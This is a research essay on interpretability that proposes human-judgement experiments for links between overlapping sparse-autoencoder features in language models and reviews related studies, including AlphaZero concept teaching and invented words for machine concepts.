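Suppose that removing the virus feature weakens the fever feature by 30%, and removing the fever feature weakens the virus feature by 18%. The difference, D, is then 12 percentage points. Geometric overlap should contribute similar amounts to both effects, so most of its contribution would cancel in D. If the doctor–hospital pairs also had an average D of 12 points, the asymmetry between virus and fever would not be evidence of causation.

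The controls also need to account for word associations that are stronger in one direction. For example, "stork" may bring "baby" to mind more readily than the reverse, though neither causes the other. Barr found in *Exploring the asymmetrical representation of causal relations in semantic memory* that the timing of the words affects associative and causal asymmetries differently. *The influence of temporal order on the recognition of causal relations* describes experiments with word pairs that are equally associated in both directions. These pairs would be a good starting point for the causal pairs.

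A value of D near zero would be hard to interpret. Readers often infer a cause from its effect, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, and learning inferences in both directions would help a model predict text. A model could therefore represent that viruses cause fevers and still have equally strong influences in both directions. A positive D could also arise because texts tend to mention causes before effects, so the model gets more training at predicting in that order. Testing pairs such as breakfast and lunch, which have a usual order but no causal link, would help rule this out.

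## How to test feature pairs against human judgement

Researchers have to ask people whether they recognise the links between a model's features, and no published study seems to have done so. An experiment on feature pairs can borrow methods from studies that asked people about single features, and from psychologists, who have measured links between words for decades.

### Human ratings of single features

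Most human studies of features are small. In a blinded comparison from 2024, five people gave 405 ratings to features from three types of SAE for Gemma 2 9B, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a feature had mostly one meaning. The three types received similar ratings, but each had only 135, so a share of answers near 50% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

People can agree well about single features. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of descriptions of 40 features and agreed on 37. Cohen's kappa was 0.83, about twice the agreement between the two language models that judged Gong and colleagues' feature pairs. In *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about when 30 features in Gemma 2 2B would fire. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the human and model scores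 was 0.74.

This match is weak support for GPT-5-mini's judgements of Gong and colleagues' pairs. Predicting whether a feature fires on a text has a right answer, but deciding whether two features are related depends on how strong a link the judge requires.

Larger studies have to deal with cost and careless answers. Many of them show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a description fits. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out, this measures only recall, the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the description. For example, the description "an animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on lizards, even though it is too broad.

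*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how well a description follows a neuron's activity across a whole collection of images. Paying three people to label every image would have cost about $600 per description, so the researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of labels about thirtyfold. They picked images more often if the neuron was active and an image model detected the described concept. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weighted the images so that one with ten times the usual chance of selection counted a tenth as much.

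They also measured how often crowdworkers made mistakes, which was about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard". This matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters both report seeing it, the probability that it is there is only

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

A majority vote would record the concept as present. Oikarinen and colleagues combined ratings with this kind of calculation and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many. Together, the two methods lowered the cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions to $720, with two people rating each of 90 images per neuron.

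However, the fivefold saving depended on replacing the fixed 1% with the image model's estimate for each image. With the fixed figure, the method did about as well as a majority vote. The estimates also raised the scores. In one network, the best descriptions had an average correlation with neuron activity of 0.24 with the estimates and 0.15 without them. Some of that increase may come from the image model rather than the raters, so a study of human judgement should probably not use the estimates, despite the saving.

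Crowdworkers may also lack the knowledge to judge specialised features. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, therefore asked five medical experts to predict whether features were active in an SAE trained on vectors for whole medical passages and search queries. Each expert read a feature's description and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive.

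With 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for this 90% success rate runs from about 74% to 97%. The researchers also drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows that experts can read the best features but not whether they can read typical ones.

All of these studies test one feature at a time. The annotators in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) saw two neurons side by side, each represented by 16 images, but they judged only which set of images was more focused on a single thing, not whether the two sets were related.

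### Measures of association between words

Psychologists' measures of word association differ in which links they can detect. In one of them, the free association task, people read a word and write down the first words that come to mind. The largest English collection, from the Small World of Words project, covers 12,282 words and has three answers from each of 100 people for every word. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compares some of these answers with those of language models. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand" first, and the group gave 30 different first answers. Qwen 2.5 32B answered "sand" in all 100 attempts, so repeated answers from a model can be a poor substitute for a group of people.

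Free association detects strong links but easily misses weak ones. If 1% of people would answer "driftwood" to "beach", there is a 37% chance that nobody in a group of 100 will (0.99¹⁰⁰). *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports 55 sets of answers for each of 5,877 words, and with 55 people the chance rises to 58%. More than half of the distinct answers in that collection occur only once. The participants are also unrepresentative, since 71% are women and most of those who reported their education have a degree. If a link is missing from these norms, that is therefore weak evidence that people don't see it.

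The answers also don't show how two words are related. "Curly" leads to "hair" and "holiday" to "vacation", but only the second pair are synonyms. But word associations seem to contain information about feelings and appearance that is harder to extract from text. In *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (2021), De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues tried to predict people's similarity judgements from text statistics and from word associations. Adding visual and affective information improved the predictions from text more than those from associations.

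Ratings are better at detecting weak links. In a Polish study, *Establishing semantic relatedness through ratings, reaction times, and semantic vectors*, people rated weakly related word pairs significantly higher than unrelated ones. Reversing the words in a pair did not change the ratings, so causal links need a separate question.

The meaning of a rating also depends on the question raters were asked. SimLex-999, for example, contains ratings of similarity of kind, while WordSim-353 and MEN contain ratings of looser relatedness. Few word pairs have separate human ratings for taxonomic and thematic relations, so Xiao and colleagues had three language models rate 71,346 pairs and trained a scorer on the results. The scorer's correlation with human ratings is 0.67 for taxonomic relations and 0.51 for thematic ones, which is accurate enough to help choose control pairs but not to replace human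 raters.

Asking people to rate a pair also encourages them to look for a link, and a determined rater can find one between almost any two things. Conversely, people may have associations they can't put into words.

Semantic priming can detect such associations. Participants see one word, the prime, and then decide as quickly as possible whether a second string of letters is a word. They recognise "cat" slightly faster after "dog" than after "bus". *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in a study of 25,163 people across 19 languages. In an earlier project with English words, the difference in response time was 23 to 25 milliseconds.

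Part of the semantic priming effect is automatic and doesn't require people to be aware of the prime, according to a review by Mangat, Taikh and colleagues (2026), *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming*. Given more time, people may also guess which word will come next or check whether the two words fit together. Estimates suggest these strategies take about 300 milliseconds, and they are more useful when many of the pairs are related. A test for links that people can't state should therefore use short intervals between the two words and plenty of unrelated pairs.

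Priming is too noisy to classify single pairs and is more useful for comparing averages over many pairs. If researchers split the data in half and measure each pair's priming in both halves, the two sets of measurements agree only modestly. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reports a reliability of 0.52 and calls that high for this task. If this is the reliability of the full data, even a perfect predictor of priming would correlate with the measurements at only about √0.52, or 0.72.

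### Forced choice and free association in language models

Researchers can give language models some of the same tests and compare the answers with what happens inside the model. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. In the forced-choice task, the model was shown a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Comparing each noun with all the others took 313 trials. In the free association task, the model produced five words of its own in response to a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times for each noun.

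Two nouns counted as similar in a task if the model gave similar answers to them. The researchers compared these similarities with the cosine similarities between the model's activation vectors for the nouns. The correlation averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association across models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors.

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of possible answers. Forced choice makes the model compare each noun with the same fixed set, while open answers are spread over so many words that two related nouns may share few of them. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, since both tasks produced a little over 600 usable answers per noun.

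Forced choice did only slightly better than free association at finding close neighbours. A noun's five nearest neighbours by activation vector included 20% of its five nearest by forced choice and 18% of its five nearest by free association. The gap was wider for larger neighbourhoods, so the advantage of forced choice seems to come mainly from weaker links. The gap was also wider for abstract categories such as feelings than for concrete ones such as animals.

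This experiment tests whether a model's answers match its own activations. No people took part, so the results don't show that the answers or the activations match human judgement. Even the better task gave an incomplete picture of the activations, which had a correlation of 0.74 with the average of the other models' activations. Still, forced choice seems a sensible format for asking people about weak links between features, because it avoids scattered answers.

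### Choosing the pairs and their controls

The missing experiment would compare two groups of feature pairs: those whose directions overlap strongly and those whose directions barely overlap. It could use an SAE for a single model, such as Gemma 2 2B. Researchers should draw the overlapping pairs at random from all features that fire reasonably often, without selecting for dissimilar labels. Otherwise the result would apply only to an unusual subset, as it does in Gong and colleagues' study.

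Very strong overlaps are rare, so researchers may want to oversample them and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 90% of overlapping pairs have a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10% have a higher one, but the sample contains 400 of each. If raters see a link in 20% of the weaker overlaps and 60% of the stronger ones, the weighted estimate for all overlapping pairs is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 24%, whereas the unweighted average is 40%.

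Each feature should appear in at most one pair, because a single feature that overlaps with hundreds of others could dominate the results. Researchers should also report separately any pairs whose features fire on nearly the same tokens. People would easily see a link between these features, but often only because the SAE has learned almost the same feature twice.

Each overlapping pair then needs a control pair with little overlap that is similar in four other respects:

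| Property to match | How to measure it | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Label similarity | Similarity of the labels' text embeddings | Overlapping features simply have more similar labels |
| Word form | Shared spellings and abbreviations among the tokens that activate the features | Raters notice a shared word, such as "Card" |
| Frequency | Share of tokens on which each feature fires | Common features have more varied texts, which are easier to connect |
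| Corpus co-occurrence | How often the subjects of the two features appear in the same passage, compared with chance | Overlap adds nothing to what text statistics already reveal |

Researchers should measure co-occurrence from the words in the passages rather than from how often the features fire together, because features often fail to fire on texts that match their labels. Psychologists use similar matching to compare types of relation. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* compares 78 thematic pairs, 85 taxonomic pairs and 89 pairs that combine into a phrase. In all three groups, few people respond with the second word when shown the first.

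Strict matching can also remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Doctors and hospitals appear in the same texts because they belong to the same scenes, so a control pair that co-occurs just as often will usually have a thematic link of its own. Similar labels can also reflect a real link. Researchers should therefore compare each overlapping pair with a second control matched only for word form and frequency. This looser comparison tests whether people recognise any link between overlapping features, while the stricter one tests whether overlap reveals more about such links than labels and text statistics do.

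The experiment also needs pairs from an untrained network, since SAEs for such networks can also have features with good labels. Researchers would train the same type of SAE on a version of the model with random weights, select its most strongly overlapping pairs and match them with controls in the same way. Keeping the trained token embeddings would make this a stricter test of what the later layers have learned. If raters preferred the overlapping pair in 64% of comparisons for the trained network and 58% for the untrained one, only the six-point difference would be evidence of learned structure.

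In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features in image models with human annotations. As a baseline, they subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights, because larger dictionaries contain more features that match an annotation by chance. Most of the existing measures they tried couldn't reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

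### What the raters would read and answer

Raters should see the texts on which the features fire, not labels written by a language model. For each feature, six 32-token snippets taken from the full range of activation strengths would show more than the strongest examples alone. The two pairs in a comparison should have equal numbers of marked tokens, so that raters can't use the marks as a clue. The snippets for the two features in a pair should also come from different documents, because overlapping features often fire on the same tokens, and raters who saw the same sentence twice might conclude that the features are related.

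To compare two pairs, a rater would read 24 snippets, or about 580 words, which takes two to three minutes. Raters shouldn't know which pair overlaps. They would also have to work without chatbots, or the study would again measure a language model's judgement. Features for computer code or medicine should go to raters who know those subjects.

Raters would first choose the pair whose features are more closely connected. They should have to choose even when unsure, so that guessing gives exactly 50%, but they could mark the answer as a guess. They would then answer separate questions about each pair:

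- Do the two things play different parts in the same scene or event?
- Does one of them help to bring about the other, and if so, which one?
- Are they things of the same kind?
- Is the connection only a shared word or spelling?

The last two questions let raters record links that are neither thematic nor causal. Without them, raters might report the link between playing cards and an economist named Card as thematic.

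Affective links need a different approach, because people who see two features together may imagine that they share a mood. One group of raters could instead judge each feature separately, without seeing the pairs, on how pleasant, intense and powerful its subject seems, much as in the semantic differential. Two features would count as affectively linked if their ratings were close on all three scales.

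### Predicting unseen text

A plausible explanation for a link may still be wrong. To find out whether explanations hold up, researchers could test them on texts that nobody used to write them:

1. Show one group of raters some texts for both features and have them describe the link in a sentence. They do this for overlapping and control pairs without knowing which is which.
2. Find new passages in which the first feature fires and the second has not yet fired, and cut them off at that point. Match a passage whose continuation activates the second feature with one whose continuation does not.
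3. Show a new group the original texts, the sentence and the two shortened passages. Have them choose the passage that goes on to activate the second feature.
4. Have another group make the same choice without the sentence.

Suppose the explanation for a feature pair is that Beethoven is linked to frustration because he went deaf. Raters who have read it should expect the frustration feature to fire after a passage about his later life rather than one about a concert programme. If the explanation is correct, they should be right more often than raters who haven't read it. An invented explanation should not improve raters' predictions.

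Researchers should then compare the advantage for overlapping pairs with the advantage for control pairs, because people will sometimes describe a real link between features that don't overlap. They could also change a single detail, as Klotz and colleagues did when they made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. If deafness is the reason for the link, replacing "deaf" with "famous" should weaken the frustration feature.

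This method won't work for features that rarely fire in the same passage. For those, researchers should be able to use an explanation of the overlap to predict other overlaps. For example, if the explanation is that both features represent third-person pronouns, researchers could predict which other pronoun features overlap before measuring them.

A priming experiment could check the pairs in which raters see no link, if a single word represents each feature well. The effect would probably be small. If 28.6% of overlapping pairs had an ordinary priming effect of 24 milliseconds and the rest had none, the average would be about 7 milliseconds. Detecting an effect 3.5 times smaller takes about 12 times as many measurements, so this would be the most expensive part of the study.

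### How many pairs the experiment needs

The number of comparisons depends on how often people would really choose the overlapping pair. If that rate is p, the number needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In Gong and colleagues' matched comparison, GPT-5-mini chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. If people chose it at the same rate, 94 comparisons would be enough, but if they chose it 55% of the time, 783 would be needed.

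Careless answers increase these numbers. If raters give the wrong answer 13% of the time, like the crowdworkers who labelled images, the observed rate moves towards 50%:

observed rate = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2 × 0.13)

A true rate of 64.3% would then appear as 60.6%. Testing thematic, causal and affective links separately also gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but the stricter threshold requires more comparisons.

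| True rate | One test, no errors | One test, 13% errors | Three tests, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.3% | 94 | 173 | 126 |
| 60% | 194 | 356 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,431 | 1,045 |

These numbers count independent comparisons, not individual answers. If 20 people judge the same five comparisons, they produce 100 answers but reveal little about the model's other features, so it is usually better to add pairs than raters. With a majority vote among three raters, each with a 13% error rate, the number of comparisons needed would fall from the 173 in the table to 115, but the number of answers would rise to 345.

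Measuring the size of an effect takes more comparisons than detecting it. With 94 comparisons and an observed rate of 64.3%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 74%. With 783, it would be 61% to 68%. Distinguishing a trained network at 64.3% from an untrained one at 55% would take about 433 comparisons for each network.

A main experiment with 800 comparisons and two raters for each seems feasible. It would use 3,200 different features, which a dictionary of 16,000 can supply if enough of them have suitable matches. At four minutes per comparison, the raters would need about 107 hours, but this estimate may be too low. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two image features and predict their activity. At that pace, a comparison of four features would take 50 minutes, and the total would exceed 1,300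 hours. Researchers should measure the time per comparison in a pilot study before they choose the final number of pairs.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

People disagree with one another, so raters would not choose the overlapping pair every time even if a model's links matched human judgement as closely as possible. Researchers could estimate the highest achievable rate by having ten or more people judge the same 100 comparisons.

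Suppose two randomly chosen raters give the same answer 70% of the time. If each comparison has a consensus answer and every rater departs from it with the same probability e, the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.7 gives an e of about 0.184, so each rater gives the consensus answer about 81.6% of the time. An observed rate of 64.3% would then be 45% of the way from guessing (50%) to this ceiling (14.3 / 31.6). If raters never disagreed, the ceiling would be 100% and the same rate would be 29% of the way there.

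If raters agreed only 50% of the time, there would be no consensus to compare the model with, and the experiment couldn't provide evidence for or against correspondence. Even if raters agreed, they might all have missed the same link because the snippets were uninformative. The study should include some pairs with obvious links, such as features for doctors and hospitals, and some that are clearly unrelated. If raters can't distinguish these, the snippets are too short or too few.

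### Results for and against correspondence

Researchers should publish their criteria before collecting any answers, because otherwise almost any pattern could seem to support the conclusion they prefer. A choice rate of 55% is a reasonable threshold, though somewhat arbitrary. If raters guessed whenever they saw no link, a 55% rate would mean they recognised a link in 10% of comparisons. If the true rate were 50%, about 800 comparisons would be enough to rule out a rate of 55%.

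| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The confidence interval lies above 55% with strict controls, the rate is higher than for the untrained network, and explanations improve predictions | Strong evidence for correspondence |
| The interval lies above 55% only with the looser controls, and the rate is higher than for the untrained network | People recognise the links, but labels and text statistics may account for them |
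| The trained and untrained networks have similar rates | Little evidence that training produced the recognisable links |
| Raters prefer the overlapping pairs, but their explanations don't improve predictions | People sense a link but can't describe it correctly |
| The interval lies below 55% with both sets of controls, although raters agree and recognise the obvious links | Evidence against correspondence, at least for links people can state |
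| The choice rate is near 50%, but overlapping pairs show more priming than controls | Evidence for links that people can't state |
| Raters disagree widely or miss the obvious links | No conclusion |

Researchers should apply these criteria to each kind of relation separately. The studies of emotion and word ratings suggest that affective links are the most likely to pass, although most of those studies started from human concepts. For causal links, raters would also have to agree on which feature represents the cause. Researchers could then use the pairs raters agree on to test whether influence inside the model also runs from the cause feature to the effect feature.

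## What it would mean if most feature structure were unreadable

If researchers ran that experiment and people recognised few of the links between overlapping features, the result would be hard to interpret on its own, because a feature or link can be unreadable for different reasons. There may be nothing in it to describe, or nobody may have found the right description yet. People may also lack the concept, in which case it matters a great deal whether they could learn it.

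### Four meanings of "unreadable"

| Meaning | Possible example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with no content | An overlap left over from an accident of training | It doesn't recur in other training runs, and removing it doesn't make the model's predictions worse |
| Content nobody has labelled yet | A feature for a chemical notation, shown to raters who know no chemistry | A specialist, or anyone given better examples, finds a description in ordinary words that predicts new cases |
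| A concept people lack but can learn | A pattern in chess positions that players have no name for | People predict unseen cases better after studying examples, and better than people who studied unrelated ones |
| A concept people cannot learn | A rule with thousands of conditions and no simpler form | Removing it harms the model's predictions, but people don't improve even with long practice and good tools |

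Noise is hard to identify because even an accidental overlap between features can change a model's output when researchers intervene on one of them. Recurrence is better evidence of meaning, and Gong and colleagues found overlaps that seemed to recur in two models, although their matching was loose. A feature that fails to recur may still have content, since SAEs can divide the same activity into different features on each run.

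The most direct test is to remove the overlap and see whether the model gets worse at predicting text. If the overlap is an accident, removing it should not hurt the model's predictions and may even improve them. This test can mislead, because later layers may have learned to compensate for an accidental overlap, in which case removing it would cause errors.

No experiment can prove that people are unable to learn a concept, since a better teacher might succeed. Repeated failure would be evidence that they can't, especially if the same people learned other concepts from the same kind of training.

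### Features finer than words

Single features might also be unreadable because they are smaller units than the concepts people have words for. English has one word, "uncle", for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while some languages have two. A speaker of one of those languages might think a feature for "uncle" responds to two different things. Similarly, a feature that looks polysemantic to us could be one coherent component that our vocabulary splits up, and the model might build familiar concepts by combining several such components.

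An extreme case shows how far this could go. Suppose a model uses three features to distinguish eight subjects:

| Subject | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | on | on | on |
| Opera | on | on | off |
| Tax law | on | off | on |
| Volcanoes | on | off | off |
| Knitting | off | on | on |
| Bees | off | on | off |
| Rivers | off | off | on |
| Sleep | off | off | off |

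Feature A fires on chess, opera, tax law and volcanoes, so nobody could give it a sensible label. Yet the combination of which of the three features fire identifies the subject exactly. Twenty such features could distinguish about a million subjects. SAEs probably don't learn codes this dense, since their training rewards using few features at a time, but a milder version could still leave many individual features without a good label.

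The components that Deng and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B reliably changed the model's answers despite their odd labels. That result fits this view, but bad labels would explain it equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people texts that activate a whole group of features and checking whether they can predict when the group activates better than when its individual members do. The researchers would need to compare the group with random groups that activate equally rarely, because any combination activates on fewer texts than its parts and may look more coherent for that reason alone.

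If features are finer than words, a low share of readable features would make a model seem less readable than it is, because some features would be readable only in combination. Finding the right combinations would still be a lot of work. A dictionary of 16,000 features contains about 128 million pairs and 680 billion groups of three, so researchers would need a way to identify the groups the model uses.

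### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore continuations. Although AlphaZero trained on no human games, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network's activations accurately predict many human chess concepts.

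Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity and searched for useful directions without deciding in advance what they should be about:

1. They selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Choosing well in these positions probably requires something the program learned late in training.
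2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from the same search. For each concept they looked for the direction v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

   v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

   where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activation vectors along the preferred line and a worse one. The preferred line therefore always has at least as much of the concept. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
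3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games and from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which eliminated another 27.1%.

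Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all of whom have held a world championship title, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

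| Grandmaster | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero eventually puts the bishop on the same square, but first uses it to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king. A few moves later, this weakness makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards. Other concepts were harder to teach. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before training but missed AlphaZero's move in a related puzzle afterwards, where it gained space instead of winning back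 material.

The improvement is encouraging, but less certain than the published statistics suggest. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But given how many scores rose and fell, the standard error can't be much below 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight against two would occur about 11% of the time.

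The grandmasters also had no control group, although the student networks did. The grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. A comparison with grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would settle the question.

It is also unclear how new the concepts were. The second filter measures whether AlphaZero's network uses a direction more in its own games than in human games, so it can pass ideas that players already know. Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, for example, and only the way AlphaZero combines it with other ideas is new. Schut and colleagues can describe the concepts only roughly, so the grandmasters seem to have become better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without anyone having a precise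 description of what they learned. That meets only half of the standard for readability used here.

A model's concepts are easier for people to learn in chess than in language. AlphaZero's move is usually better than the alternatives, and a player can work through the continuation to see why. A similar experiment with a language model could replace the puzzles with texts and ask people whether a feature fires on each one, which also has a right answer. But a text feature has no equivalent of winning the game, so someone who half understood it would get little help from experience. There is also no obvious group of experts on a feature that combines, say, medicine with punctuation.

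We can't use Schut and colleagues' experiment to estimate how many machine concepts people could learn, because the filters removed more than 98% of the candidates before anyone saw them. The first filter may also have removed the wrong ones, since it tests what a network, rather than a person, can learn. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) found that when two networks train together as teacher and student, the teacher's examples work well for the student but usually make no sense to people. When the two networks trained in turns instead, the teacher produced examples that people could interpret.

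### Inventing words for machine concepts

Chess grandmasters can learn a concept from examples alone, but people need a name for it if they want to discuss it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines don't yet share. A useful word must be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. They add that a new name discourages people from assuming a machine concept is the same as a familiar human one. If researchers call a neuron that tracks positive and negative reviews "the sentiment neuron", they may stop looking for ways it differs from sentiment.

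Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at length, but point out that people couldn't easily talk about buildings if they had to define "house" every time. They also acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't amount to understanding it. A new word therefore helps with concepts that people can learn, but its existence isn't evidence that they can learn the concept it names. Machines also have trouble with words that people invent. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an experiment in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average.

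Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma 3 4B invented words by adding new tokens to its vocabulary and training only their embeddings. Each training example paired a request, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with an answer that had the desired property, such as being one sentence long. They then asked the model what the new word meant and used its reply in place of the word. If the reply produced the same kind of answer, they counted it as a working description.

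The table shows how far each method moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, where 100% means the model matched them.

| Property of the answers | Invented word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
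| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions in ordinary words usually worked almost as well as the invented word, which supports the idea that people could label much of the unlabelled content. But six of the seven properties are easy to name, and so is the frequent use of "like", which the descriptions mostly missed. We can therefore learn little from these results about concepts for which people have no description.

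Some of the model's synonyms seemed unrelated to the property but still worked. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In a similar test, asking for "a record answer" did not change the length, so not every odd word has this effect.

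The term "machine-only" overstates the evidence, because nobody asked people what they thought a "lack" answer would be. Some might well guess that it leaves things out. Other odd synonyms may be left over from training. For example, the word for answers with many uses of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and the model gave its synonyms as "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The model seems to have described the word's starting point rather than what it had learned. Still, the Gemini result shows that two models can respond to a word in a way its human users didn't expect.

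One of the invented words comes closer to a real machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. People have no simple description of what makes an answer more probable to Gemini. When asked for such answers, the model succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. The word gives people some control over the property, but nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise it.

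### Concepts people could not learn

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls concepts alien if they influence a model's computation but nobody could translate them into human terms. It distinguishes these from merely unfamiliar concepts, which people could grasp with effort or a good explanation. If much of a model's computation depended on alien concepts, interpretability research could not achieve its main aim.

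Researchers in the field therefore rely on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class. The weak form claims this only for most of that intelligence's behaviour. The idea is inspired by computing, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind capable of general explanation can likewise understand any other, with notes and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present explanatory optimism as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and leave others to define the class of intelligences and the meaning of "most".

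The analogy with computers also suggests a weakness, since a slow computer can simulate a fast one but take too long to be useful. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes the related point that people can handle only a limited number of conditions at once. Suppose the exact rule for when a feature fires consists of 10,000 conditions, each in plain English. At five seconds per condition, reading the rule would take about 14 hours. Reading the rules for 16,000 features would take one person over 100 years of full-time work. Although each condition would be readable, the features would in practice be as hard to understand as features with alien meanings.

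Whether a concept is alien may depend on how much time and accuracy we require. A person might learn a rough version of the rule in ten minutes and predict nine cases out of ten. Nobody has yet shown that any feature of a language model is alien, and the failure of language models to explain a pair from ten short texts is not evidence that one is.

### Agreement between models

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to shrink as models improve. One reason to think so comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. Fewer representations work for a network that has to perform more tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

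Huh and colleagues tested this with images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they listed the other images to which a vision model gave the most similar vectors. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each list had ten entries, they would share one or two. With 1,000 images, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

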